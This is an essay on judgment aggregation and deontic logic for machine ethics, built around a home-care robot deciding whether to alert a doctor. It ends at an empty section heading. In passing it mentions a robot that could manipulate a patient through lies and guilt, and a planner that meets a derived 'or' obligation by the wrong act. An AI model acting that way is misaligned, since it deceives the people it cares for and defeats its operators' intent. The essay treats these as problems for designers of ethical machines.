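# Moral judgments in formal logic, judgment aggregation and the limits for machine ethics

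## What happens when connected moral judgments are put to a vote

Judgment aggregation is the study of procedures that turn the yes-or-no judgments of several people on connected questions into judgments of the group. Economists, philosophers, political scientists, lawyers and computer scientists work on it, and its first examples came from courts. The questions can also be moral ones, and these matter for machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that represent moral considerations explicitly and reason with them. One objective of machine ethics, according to *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), is to develop computational techniques that bring ethical behaviour into a machine's decisions.

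Take a robot that looks after a patient at home. The patient has fallen ill during the night and has told the robot not to call anyone. The robot could alert the doctor against this wish, and its operator asks three advisers whether it ought to. They give their judgments on three sentences:

- p: The patient is in serious danger.
- p→Oa: If the patient is in serious danger, the robot ought to alert the doctor.
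- Oa: The robot ought to alert the doctor.

"Oa" means "a ought to be done", where a is the act of alerting the doctor. For now, Oa is treated as a single unit with no inner structure, and the arrow is the ordinary "if-then" of propositional logic, which deals with "not", "and", "or" and "if". Adviser 1 accepts all three sentences. Adviser 2 agrees that the danger is serious but thinks a patient of sound mind may refuse help even then, and so rejects both the rule and the alert. Adviser 3 accepts the rule but thinks the symptoms are harmless and sees no other reason to call, and so rejects the alert.

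| | p | p→Oa | Oa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Adviser 2 | yes | no | no |
| Adviser 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A set of sentences is consistent if all of them can be true together. A set entails a further sentence if that sentence must be true whenever everything in the set is true. Here p and p→Oa entail Oa, so nobody can consistently accept the first two and reject the last. No adviser does this, but the majority does. It accepts that the patient is in serious danger and that, if so, the robot ought to alert the doctor. It also answers "no" to Oa, which means "it is not the case that the robot ought to alert the doctor".

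The inconsistency comes from how the majorities overlap. Advisers 1 and 2 accept p, advisers 1 and 3 accept the rule, and advisers 2 and 3 reject Oa. Any two of these majorities share a member, and because that member is consistent, the two majority judgments must be consistent with each other. But no adviser belongs to all three majorities, so the consistency of each adviser does not guarantee that the three judgments are consistent together. List and Pettit (2002) explain their own cases in the same way in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the paper that gave the field its first formal model.

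A robot that simply looked up the vote on Oa would not alert the doctor. If the patient's daughter later asked why, the record of votes would contain only reasons for alerting the doctor. Reasoning from the collective judgments would be worse, because in classical logic an inconsistent set of sentences entails every sentence. A robot that took the three majority judgments as premises could derive both that it ought to alert the doctor and that it has no obligation to do so.

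### The basic model

The example contains everything needed for the general model, which List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out in plain terms. The agenda is the set of sentences, each with its negation, on which the group is to judge. Writing ¬ for "not", the agenda of the care robot is

X = {p, ¬p, p→Oa, ¬(p→Oa), Oa, ¬Oa}.

A judgment set contains the sentences on the agenda that one adviser accepts. Those of the three advisers are

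J₁ = {p, p→Oa, Oa}, J₂ = {p, ¬(p→Oa), ¬Oa}, J₃ = {¬p, p→Oa, ¬Oa}.

Each set is consistent and also complete, meaning that it contains either the sentence or its negation for every sentence on the agenda. The list (J₁, J₂, J₃) is a profile. An aggregation rule is a function F that turns each admissible profile into a collective judgment set. Under majority voting with n advisers, F(J₁, …, Jₙ) contains exactly the sentences of X that more than n/2 advisers accept. For the profile above, majority voting returns {p, p→Oa, ¬Oa}.

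Only four judgment sets on this agenda are both consistent and complete: the three in the table, and the set of someone who thinks the patient is safe but finds another reason to alert the doctor. Three advisers can therefore produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. Majority voting gives an inconsistent result in six of them, those in which each adviser holds a different one of the three sets in the table. This count doesn't measure how often real advisers would split this way, but it does show that a designer could test majority voting on many cases without encountering the problem.

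Other aggregation methods avoid the contradiction in this profile, but each has a drawback. A method that accepts only what all three advisers accept returns the empty set, which is consistent but gives no guidance to a robot that has to act. A method that always copies adviser 2 is consistent and complete but ignores the other two advisers. The premise-based procedure takes votes only on p and the rule, then derives the conclusion from the results, which overrides the majority on Oa. List and Pettit proved that no aggregation method can meet a short list of attractive conditions on agendas of this kind, so the difficulties are not specific to majority voting.

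The requirement that judgment sets be complete is already somewhat doubtful. An adviser without medical training may have no view on whether the danger is serious, yet completeness requires the adviser to answer yes or no. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, points out that "not judging that p" differs from "judging that not p", and that the difference disappears once every judgment set must be complete.

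### What counts as a moral judgment

In this model a moral judgment is the acceptance or rejection of a sentence with moral content. Of the three sentences, p is factual, Oa is moral, and the rule joins the two. Most practical moral questions mix facts and morality in this way. Mongin similarly says that people cannot evaluate any state of affairs without having made factual judgments about it, so a theory that covers only the final verdict leaves out part of what they disagree about.

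In *Unpacking the Court*, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) distinguished judgments from preferences, and the field still relies on their distinction. A person who prefers meat makes a claim only about her own values, and she is the final authority on it. Another person may prefer fish without either being wrong. But if one holds that meat is healthier and the other that fish is, at least one of them is mistaken, and each has a reason to think again.

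Kornhauser and Sager argue that moral claims are matters of judgment rather than taste. They imagine one person who holds that every human life is deeply and equally valuable and another who holds that nobody need value any life except her own. Even if neither can convince the other, each thinks the other is wrong, whereas people who like fish don't think that people who dislike it are wrong. A sceptic may reply that moral argument always ends in values that people simply adopt. Kornhauser and Sager are willing to grant this for the sake of argument, because claims of the form "given this value, that follows" would still be matters of judgment. That is enough for the care robot example, because even if adviser 1 has no further reason for accepting the rule about alerting, the fact that Oa follows from the rule and p is not a matter of taste.

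The distinction affects how fully a group must explain its decisions. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa both go by quality, but Patricia thinks the bistro is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is nearby. If the friends voted on the reasons, they would make quality the test and judge the ribs better, so they would go to the rib restaurant. If they voted directly on where to eat, they would choose the bistro. Nobody should object to the direct vote, because its purpose was to give the friends what they wanted, and the bistro does that for two of them. If "the robot ought to alert the doctor" expressed a preference of this kind, the operator could count the votes on Oa and ignore the rest.

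Judgments also have no degrees. List and Pettit model them on assent and dissent, and distinguish them from credences, which are degrees of confidence. An adviser can judge that serious danger is 70 per cent probable, but she is then answering yes or no to a sentence about probability. This simplification loses information. In another example from *The Many as One*, experts must decide on a drastic cut in car emissions, which all agree is justified if and only if severe warming is coming and no new technology will prevent the damage. Suppose an expert is 70 per cent sure of each condition, on independent grounds. She will judge that each one holds, which favours the cut. But her confidence that both hold should be only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, so she should think it slightly more likely than not that the cut is unjustified.

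Numerical values can show how much is at stake. For example, a moral theory might assign a value of 8 to alerting the doctor and 5 to silence. A "yes" to Oa doesn't include this information, so an adviser who thinks the alert is a matter of life and death casts the same vote as one who thinks it is barely required.

Moral judgments include deontic judgments, about what someone ought to do, may do or must not do, and evaluative judgments, about what is good, bad or better. An adviser can accept "it would be good if the doctor knew" and still reject Oa, because she thinks the patient's refusal settles what the robot may do. Mongin therefore lists "it is obligatory that" and "it is desirable that" as separate operators that a logic for judgment aggregation can contain.

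Comparative evaluations can run into the same problem as the deontic example. Suppose the advisers rank three acts: alerting the doctor, calling the family and waiting. The first adviser ranks them in that order. The second puts calling the family first, then waiting, then alerting the doctor. The third puts waiting first, then alerting the doctor, then calling the family. The advisers judge by two to one that alerting the doctor is better than calling the family, that calling the family is better than waiting, and that waiting is better than alerting the doctor. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Because Condorcet treated a ranking as a set of accepted propositions of the form "A is preferable to B", Mongin counts him as a distant precursor of judgment aggregation.

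### From a contract dispute to a general problem

The modern theory began with the study of courts where several judges sit together. In the standard example, a plaintiff claims damages for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges see the case as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
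| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on the case as a whole, but loses if they vote on each issue and then apply the law to the results. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, call this the doctrinal paradox. They find it unfortunate because the merits ought to decide a case, and here the decision depends on a voting method the court may never have considered.

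Accounts of the subject's origins differ slightly. List traces the contract example to the 1986 article, whereas Mongin traces the paradox to a 1992 paper by Kornhauser alone and the example to the joint article of 1993. Grossi and Pigozzi (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation*, mention that the French mathematician Poisson and the Italian legal theorist Vacca had discovered similar problems even earlier, in 1837 and 1921 respectively.

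In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) argues that the problem can also arise outside the courts, in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, whether or not a legal doctrine specifies which reasons count. He therefore prefers the word "discursive", and he uses "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a paradox in the strict sense. In his example, the workers who own a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution.

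List and Pettit strengthen the example by having the three workers vote on three conditions: the danger is serious, the protection works, and the loss of pay is bearable. A worker supports the sacrifice only if they accept all three. Each worker rejects a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one, but all three workers reject the sacrifice. If the group derived its decision from the votes on the conditions, it would adopt a measure that no member supports.

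The votes can also take place on different days. List and Pettit describe a political party that decides by majority vote in January to promise lower taxes, and in June to promise higher defence spending. In September it has to vote on cuts to other spending. A care robot whose advisers rule on cases one at a time would build up the same kind of record. A judgment made in spring about when patients may refuse help would bear on every similar case in autumn.

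Most of the literature uses "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin insists on distinguishing them. In the doctrinal paradox, voting on the case and voting on the issues lead to different outcomes, so stating the paradox requires knowing beforehand which questions are issues and which is the case. In the discursive dilemma, majority voting on every proposition produces judgments that contradict one another, and no proposition has to count as a reason or a conclusion. In 2001 Pettit still described the dilemma as a choice between two ways of voting. The term came to refer to the contradiction when List and Pettit included the legal doctrine among the propositions to be voted on. All three judges accept the doctrine, so the court accepts that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, that these two things together make the defendant liable, and that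 the defendant is not liable.

Mongin admits that this step made a general theory possible, but he doubts that it describes courts accurately. It treats the doctrine as another sentence of propositional logic and puts it to the same vote as the facts of the case, although judges are supposed to apply the law, not vote on it. The doctrine may even be a rule or a command rather than a proposition.

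The care robot fits both descriptions. A vote on Oa alone leads to silence, a vote on p and the rule leads to an alert, and the full list of majority judgments is inconsistent. But the advisers, unlike the judges, do not share a doctrine, which favours the discursive dilemma as the better model of moral disagreement. Adviser 2 objects only to the rule, so leaving it off the ballot would decide against adviser 2 in advance. However, Mongin's last doubt applies to moral rules with little change. If "when the patient is in serious danger, alert the doctor" is an instruction, it is neither true nor false, and a definition of consistency in terms of truth does not obviously apply to it.

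### Who or what can be a voter

In this model, a voter is anything that supplies a judgment set, so in machine ethics a voter may be a moral theory rather than a person. A theory based only on the patient's welfare could supply the judgments of adviser 1, and one that gives priority to the patient's self-determination could supply those of adviser 2. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) observes that many earlier designs for machines that make moral decisions use a single theory or goal, and proposes machines that can work with one of several. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* goes further by including several theories, which may conflict, in one decision problem. Stakeholders, meaning the people or bodies whose moral views the machine is meant to take into account, can rank these theories.

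The judgments to be combined can also come from the rules of institutions. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, discuss a smart home whose sensors detect that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and the police. Under the family's rules, it should tell the parents and, once they know, should not tell the police. Under the manufacturer's rules, it should not report its customers unless the law requires it. Under the legal rules, it should alert the police. Liao and colleagues look for an agreement through the arguments behind each position, rather than through a majority vote or a fixed ranking that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image or the user's wishes above the regulator's guidelines.

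Some of these voters fit the model better than others. People can answer any question, if only by guessing, but a manufacturer's rules may not cover marijuana or patients who refuse a doctor, which leaves the judgment set incomplete. For people, the obstacle is more likely to be gathering the information. A machine able to reason under any circumstances would have to store the moral values of everyone its acts might affect, and *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* estimates that this could mean millions of data points per person, depending on how one defines a moral value. The theory of judgment aggregation assumes that the profile is already known.

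*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that designers of ethical machines commonly test them on dilemmas. In one, a health-care robot finds that it can use lies and guilt to move its patient towards healthier habits. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build machines with explicit ethical principles, argue in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that a machine should not function autonomously in a domain where there is no consensus on correct behaviour. Under this rule, the care robot would hand the decision to a person, who would then have to deal with the same three judgment sets.

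## Writing moral judgments in logic

Defining consistency in terms of truth works for "the patient is in serious danger", which is plainly true or false. It is less clear that this definition works for "the robot ought to alert the doctor", and some philosophers have doubted that such sentences can have a logic.

### Two doubts

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised one of these doubts in 1937, and according to Sievers (2016), the legal philosopher Alf Ross named it after him in 1944. Jørgensen's dilemma consists of three claims, each of which looks right, although they cannot all be:

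- Only sentences that can be true or false can serve as premises or conclusions of a logical inference.
- Norms, such as commands, rules and permissions, are neither true nor false.
- Some inferences that contain norms are valid.

*Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen's Dilemma* (Karpov, 2013) quotes a passage that makes clear Jørgensen was writing about imperatives. Suppose the operator tells the care robot, "Whenever the patient is in serious danger, alert the doctor," and the patient is in serious danger. It seems to follow that the robot has to alert the doctor. Someone who accepted the instruction and the fact but saw no connection with the conclusion would not have understood the instruction. Yet of the three steps, only the statement about the patient is true or false.

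The other doubt, the Frege–Geach problem, concerns expressivism, the view that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe anything. Consider this argument:

- The robot ought to alert the doctor.
- If the robot ought to alert the doctor, it ought to tell the patient that the doctor is coming.
- So the robot ought to tell the patient that the doctor is coming.

Someone who asserts the opening sentence may well be expressing support for the alert. But the same words express no support when they occur after "if" in the next sentence, because an opponent of the alert could accept the whole conditional. If the meaning of the words is the attitude they express, they mean different things in the two premises, and the conclusion does not follow. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares the argument to inferring that Barclays is the shore of a body of water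 because Barclays is a bank.

The problem directly affects the care robot's agenda. Adviser 3 accepts p→Oa but rejects Oa, so an expressivist has to explain what adviser 3 accepts.

### Replies

Moral realists hold that moral sentences are true or false. On their view, "the robot ought to alert the doctor" describes a moral fact, correctly or incorrectly, so ordinary logic applies to it. If they are right, both doubts disappear for moral sentences. Kornhauser and Sager's observation that people who disagree about morality think each other mistaken fits this view, though it does not prove it. But realism does not resolve the doubts about instructions. A manufacturer's rule against reporting customers does not describe a moral fact, yet the robot may still have to reason with it.

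For such rules, it is more natural to distinguish a norm from a statement about a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example "You may park here for one hour". An official can use these words to grant a permission, and a passer-by can use them to report one that already exists. Many logicians hold that only the report is true or false, and that deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, deals with reports. On this view, "under the manufacturer's rules, the robot may not report its customers" can be true even if the rules themselves are neither true nor false. However, a logic of reports is not enough to work out what rules jointly require. If a body of rules requires a and also requires b, someone has to work out whether it requires both together before anyone can report that it does.

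Expressivists try to explain inconsistency through conflicts between attitudes. Schroeder recounts that the British philosopher R. M. Hare was hopeful about this approach because commands can also form complex sentences. Woods replies that the analogy fails. A command can follow an if-clause, as in "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one," but it cannot appear inside the if-clause, where moral sentences can.

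Simon Blackburn proposed that "if murder is wrong, then stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of murder while not disapproving of stealing. A person who accepts this conditional, disapproves of murder and doesn't disapprove of stealing therefore disapproves of their own state of mind. Mark van Roojen objected that the sentence "it is wrong to disapprove of murder and not disapprove of stealing" would then express the same attitude as the conditional, so an argument from that sentence and "murder is wrong" to "stealing is wrong" would count as valid, which it clearly is not. Blackburn later replaced higher-order disapproval with commitments to hold certain patterns of attitudes, which avoids the objection.

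Allan Gibbard's version handles sentences that mix facts and morals, such as the care robot's rule. He pairs each possible state of the world with a plan for what to do in it. Accepting p→Oa then means ruling out every pair in which the patient is in serious danger and the plan does not include alerting the doctor. Accepting p rules out every pair in which the patient is not in serious danger. In all the remaining pairs, the plan includes alerting the doctor, so Oa follows.

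Negation remains difficult for these views. There are three different things that an adviser who does not support the alert might think or fail to think:

- The adviser judges that the robot ought not to alert the doctor.
- The adviser judges that it is not the case that the robot ought to alert the doctor.
- The adviser makes no judgment that the robot ought to alert the doctor.

If planning is the only attitude available, the adviser can plan on silence or can lack a plan to alert the doctor. Neither is the judgment that the robot has no obligation, which is what a "no" to Oa means in judgment aggregation. Blackburn adds an attitude of tolerance, but Mark Schroeder objects that this assumes, without explaining it, that tolerating something conflicts with disapproving of it. Schroeder instead uses a single attitude, "being for", with more internal structure. On his account, to think murder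 wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. This structure provides enough places for "not", but to handle mixed sentences he has to treat ordinary beliefs as cases of being for something too, and Woods finds the result clunky.

In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Incurvati and Schlöder begin with two attitudes, assent and dissent, and take the conflict between them as basic. They argue that this is no worse than Schroeder's approach, which also has to assume some inconsistency. List and Pettit also model judgments on assent and dissent, so this version of expressivism is close to the one judgment aggregation would need. Woods finds none of the objections to the main expressivist programmes conclusive, but most of the programmes account for only one or two logical words.

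Judgment aggregation can proceed without settling this dispute. It requires knowing which acceptances and rejections conflict, and a realist and an expressivist whose theory succeeds would agree that the majority's three judgments about the care robot conflict. A more radical reply to Jørgensen is to drop the claim that logic deals only in truths and build a logic in which norms have no truth values. The advantages of such a logic are easier to see after looking at the system it was meant to replace.

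### Standard deontic logic

Modern deontic logic began with a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The system now known as standard deontic logic adds a single operator, O, to propositional logic, with rules of its own. If a is the sentence "the robot alerts the doctor", then Oa means "the robot ought to alert the doctor".

The rules are based on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each world, there must be at least one acceptable world, meaning one where everything obligatory in the first world happens. Oa is true at a world if and only if a is true in every world acceptable from there. Permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so "a is permitted" abbreviates ¬O¬a and is true when a holds in at least one acceptable world. "a is forbidden" abbreviates O¬a and is true when a holds in none.

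Two axioms and a rule generate the system, together with propositional logic:

- K: O(a→b) → (Oa→Ob). If a conditional ought to hold and its if-clause ought to hold, so ought its then-clause.
- D: Oa → ¬O¬a. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- Necessitation: if logic alone proves a sentence, that sentence ought to hold.

Axiom D is valid because every world has at least one acceptable world. If Oa and O¬a were both true, the doctor would be both alerted and not alerted in that acceptable world, which is impossible. Necessitation is mostly a technical convenience, but it has the odd effect that something is always obligatory, even in a universe with nobody in it.

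Agglomeration, the step from Oa and Ob to O(a∧b), where ∧ means "and", follows in five lines:

1. a→(b→(a∧b)), which is true by propositional logic.
2. O(a→(b→(a∧b))), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. Oa→O(b→(a∧b)), from line 2 by K.
4. O(b→(a∧b))→(Ob→O(a∧b)), an instance of K.
5. Oa→(Ob→O(a∧b)), from lines 3 and 4.

A similar argument gives the principle of inheritance: if a entails b, then Oa entails Ob.

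The formula ¬Oa ("not Oa") means that the robot has no obligation to alert the doctor, while O¬a ("O not-a") means that it has an obligation not to. By axiom D, O¬a entails ¬Oa, but the converse fails because an act can be neither obligatory nor forbidden. Adviser 2's "no" to Oa therefore leaves open whether alerting the doctor would wrong the patient or the robot is merely free to stay silent.

An operator who wants to know this has to put O¬a on the agenda as a separate question. Suppose one adviser then thinks the alert obligatory, another thinks it forbidden and the third thinks it optional. They reject Oa and O¬a by two votes to one each, so the group judges the alert optional. This judgment is consistent, and majority voting on these two questions can never produce an inconsistent one, because any two majorities share a member and no consistent adviser accepts both Oa and O¬a.

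Standard deontic logic cannot properly express some moral judgments. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice, but the logic makes it a contradiction because it treats whatever one ought to do as something one may not omit. The logic also classifies every act as obligatory, optional or forbidden, even if the rules do not mention it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remedy for the second problem, adding an operator that means "according to this body of rules". It can then be true that the rules do not make an act obligatory, optional or forbidden.

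### Ross's paradox and moral dilemmas

Other difficulties come from inferences the system allows. Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that if someone ought to post a letter, standard deontic logic implies that he ought to post it or burn it. In the robot's case, Oa entails O(a∨b), where ∨ means "or" and b could be "the robot sedates the patient". This follows because alerting the doctor entails alerting the doctor or sedating the patient, and the system makes anything entailed by an obligation obligatory too. A robot that sedated the patient without alerting the doctor would therefore fulfil the derived obligation.

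One defence is that O(a∨b) is true but misleading, since nobody who knew that the robot ought to call the doctor would bother to say it. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) notes that logicians usually attribute the paradox to the meaning of "or" in natural language. The defence is reasonable for a system that people consult, because people know not to read O(a∨b) as a choice. A planning program that treats each derived obligation as a goal to be achieved by the easiest means would need a safeguard, because it could satisfy O(a∨b) by doing b instead of a.

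The defence is less convincing when the inference runs from "a and b" to "b". If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then it ought to be that Jones helps Smith and Smith has been robbed. It follows that Smith ought to have been robbed. Gabbay, Horty and colleagues report in *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* that Stephen Langton observed around 1200 that a man cannot visit his sick father unless the father is sick, but that someone who wills the visit need not will the sickness. Likewise, if the man ought to visit, it does not follow that his father ought to be sick. Some logicians reply that the formula misrepresents the duty to help, which is conditional on the robbery, while others reject inheritance.

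Moral dilemmas put pressure on axiom D. Suppose the robot has promised the patient to call nobody and has promised the daughter to call the doctor if anything happens. Many people would accept both Oa and O¬a. Standard deontic logic counts such a judgment set as inconsistent, so an adviser who believed in genuine dilemmas could not submit her judgments. Dropping axiom D does not solve this, because the rest of the system then makes everything obligatory:

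1. Oa, a premise.
2. O¬a, a premise.
3. ¬a→(a→b), which is true by propositional logic.
4. O(a→b), from lines 2 and 3 by inheritance.
5. Ob, from lines 1 and 4 by K.

Here b can be any sentence, such as "the robot locks the front door". Logicians call this deontic explosion, and they have tried to stop it by giving up agglomeration (and K with it), by restricting inheritance, or by changing the logic of "not" so that a contradiction no longer entails everything. All three remedies also block harmless inferences. Suppose the robot ought to fetch the patient's tablets, and it ought to be that if it fetches the tablets, it brings water. These obligations have nothing to do with the conflict over the doctor, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the remedies lets one conclude that the robot ought to bring water. More recent adaptive logics allow this conclusion because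 they suspend the standard principles only for the obligations that are actually in conflict.

Most conflicts are not dilemmas in this strict sense. If a parent has arranged to meet a friend for lunch and her child starts to choke, she ought to take the child to hospital, because her obligation to the child outweighs her obligation to her friend. To describe such cases, W. D. Ross distinguished prima facie obligations, which other obligations can outweigh, from obligations all things considered. Standard deontic logic describes only obligations all things considered, so it can express the conclusion that the parent ought to take her child to hospital but cannot represent how she reached it.

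### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to help his neighbours but does not go. The case showed that standard deontic logic cannot represent what someone ought to do after failing in a duty. A version for the care robot, where t means "the robot tells the patient that the doctor is coming", runs as follows:

- The robot ought to alert the doctor.
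- It ought to be that if the robot alerts the doctor, it tells the patient that the doctor is coming.
- If the robot does not alert the doctor, it ought not to tell the patient that the doctor is coming.
- The robot does not alert the doctor.

These sentences are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Their most direct translation leads to a contradiction:

1. Oa, a premise.
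2. O(a→t), a premise.
3. ¬a→O¬t, a premise.
4. ¬a, a premise.
5. Oa→Ot, from line 2 by K.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by D.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. The translation puts O outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Treating both conditionals the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of the robot's instructions redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬a→¬t), it follows from Oa alone, because the doctor is alerted in every acceptable world and a conditional with a false if-clause counts as true. For the same reason, Oa would also yield the opposite instruction, O(¬a→t). If line 2 becomes a→Ot instead, it follows from the mere fact that the robot did not call. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* shows the same problem with a broken promise and the apology that should follow it.

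Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss a translation that makes the four sentences both consistent and independent. It treats the conditionals as necessary, so in every possible world Ot holds if the robot alerts the doctor and O¬t holds if it does not. But since the robot has not alerted the doctor, Oa and O¬t are both true. In every world that is acceptable from the actual one, the doctor therefore comes and the patient has not been told, which is not the ideal outcome the operator had in mind.

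### Conditional obligation

Most logicians came to write "if p, then a ought to be done" as O(a|p), by analogy with conditional probability, rather than as a combination of O with the ordinary "if-then". They treat an unconditional obligation Oa as an obligation under a condition that always holds. Bengt Hansson gave the best-known account in 1969. He ranked worlds from better to worse and counted O(a|p) as true if and only if a holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds.

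The robot's four sentences now fit together. A suitable ranking puts the worlds in this order, from best to worst:

1. The robot alerts the doctor and tells the patient.
2. It alerts the doctor and does not tell the patient.
3. It does neither.
4. It does not alert the doctor but tells the patient that the doctor is coming.

In the best worlds overall, the robot alerts the doctor, so Oa is true. In the best worlds where it alerts the doctor, it also tells the patient, so O(t|a) is true. In the best worlds where it does not alert the doctor, it does not tell the patient, so O(¬t|¬a) is true.

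Conditional obligation also fixes a problem with how the care robot's rule was written in the agenda. The ordinary arrow is true whenever its if-clause is false, so anyone who thinks that the patient is safe must accept p→Oa. An adviser who thinks both that the symptoms are harmless and that patients may refuse help in an emergency therefore cannot reject the rule without contradicting herself. She can reject it consistently if it is written as O(a|p) instead. If factual detachment is the only principle that connects the three sentences, seven of the eight possible combinations of answers are consistent, compared with four under the ordinary arrow.

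But the ranking account does not allow factual detachment, the step from p and O(a|p) to Oa. Whether Oa holds depends on the best worlds overall, where the patient may never have fallen ill. The account does allow deontic detachment, the step from Oa and O(t|a) to Ot. A logic cannot allow both steps without restriction, because in the Chisholm case factual detachment yields O¬t and deontic detachment yields Ot.

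Each choice has awkward results. With deontic detachment alone, a robot that has not called the doctor still ought to tell the patient that the doctor is coming, which would be a lie. The logic also does not derive Oa, the verdict on the alert, from p and O(a|p), so the majority's judgments p, O(a|p) and ¬Oa are no longer contradictory. The choice of logic therefore also affects the impossibility results. In *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, Parent and van der Torre (2014) argue that someone who accepts "if p, then a ought to be done" and accepts p, but sees no ground for Oa, has not understood what "if" means.

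With factual detachment alone, strange duties can follow from bad behaviour. In James Forrester's 1984 example, Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. If he will in fact kill her, factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her.

A common compromise is to allow factual detachment only when the condition can no longer be changed. At two in the morning the robot can still call the doctor, so the fact that it won't call gives it no new duties. Once the night has passed, the robot can no longer undo its failure to call, and the duties that depend on that failure apply. This seems right for both examples, but the logic must then represent time or what the agent can still do.

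### Norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. Its basic operation is factual detachment, and its norms have no truth values. A norm is a pair (p, a), which means that a ought to be done if p holds. A set N of such pairs represents a code of norms, and a set A of sentences describes the facts. An output operator takes N and A and returns the obligations that hold in the situation. The facts and the content of each obligation are ordinary sentences, so ordinary logic applies to them. The pairs are never used as premises, which answers Jørgensen's dilemma by rejecting the assumption that all reasoning with norms must derive truths from truths.

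Write Cn(A) for everything that follows from A in propositional logic, and N(A) for the second members of all pairs whose first member is in A. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, sets out four operators, two of which are enough for the robot:

out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

out₃(N, A) = ⋂ {Cn(N(B)) : A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ N(B)}

The operator out₁ takes all the logical consequences of the facts, collects what the norms require under those conditions, and returns the logical consequences of those requirements. The operator out₃ also feeds each obligation back in as if it were a fact, so that one norm can trigger another. The intersection sign ⋂ means that a sentence is in the output only if it is in Cn(N(B)) for every set B that contains the facts and is closed under logic and the norms.

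The remaining operators, out₂ and out₄, add reasoning by cases to out₁ and out₃ respectively. Suppose the robot has one norm for heart attacks and one for strokes, both requiring it to call for help, and can tell only that the patient is having one or the other. Under out₁ neither norm applies, so the robot has no obligation to call. Under out₂ it is obliged to call, because it would have to do so in either case.

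The robot now has three norms: it must alert the doctor if the patient is in serious danger (p, a), tell the patient if it alerts the doctor (a, t), and not tell the patient if it does not alert the doctor (¬a, ¬t). The table lists the obligations from which the rest of the output follows.

| Facts | out₁ | out₃ | out₃, constrained by the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | a, t | a, t |
| p, ¬a | a, ¬t | every sentence | ¬t |

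In the top row, p is not in the output. The robot has to alert the doctor because the patient is in danger, but nothing requires the patient to be in danger. In the bottom row, the robot has failed to call, and out₃ fails because it feeds a back in alongside the fact ¬a, and everything follows from this contradiction.

Constrained input/output logic prevents the breakdown by leaving out norms. It finds the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with given constraints, which in this case are the facts that can no longer be changed. Any set that contains (p, a) yields a, which conflicts with ¬a. The set {(a, t), (¬a, ¬t)} causes no conflict, and its output is ¬t. The robot should therefore not tell the patient that a doctor is coming, which is the answer that seemed right in Chisholm's case.

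The constrained output no longer contains the duty to alert the doctor, although Steen remarks of such cases that a violated obligation is in principle still in force. A robot that used only this output would have instructions for what to do after its failure but no record of the failure. To detect it, the robot's designer would also have to run the unconstrained out₁ and look for obligations that contradict the facts.

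The operator out₃ also shares a doubtful feature of deontic detachment, since it outputs t as a duty in its own right. Parent and van der Torre illustrate the problem with an example from the philosopher John Broome: you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you exercise hard every day you ought to eat heartily, but it does not seem to follow that you ought to eat heartily whether or not you exercise. They propose a logic that keeps t tied to the earlier duty, so that Oa and O(t|a) imply O(a∧t) but not Ot. This requires giving up inheritance, since otherwise O(a∧t) would entail Ot, and without inheritance Ross's paradox disappears too.

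Treating norms as pairs makes the language less expressive. In input/output logic, an obligation is an output, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear how to negate one, put it into a conditional or place it inside another obligation. The care robot's agenda contains ¬Oa, so the advisers could not vote on it in this language as it stands. They could instead vote on whether (p, a) should belong to the robot's code, which comes close to merging rule systems, or on statements about what a code requires, which are true or false.

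### Rules with exceptions

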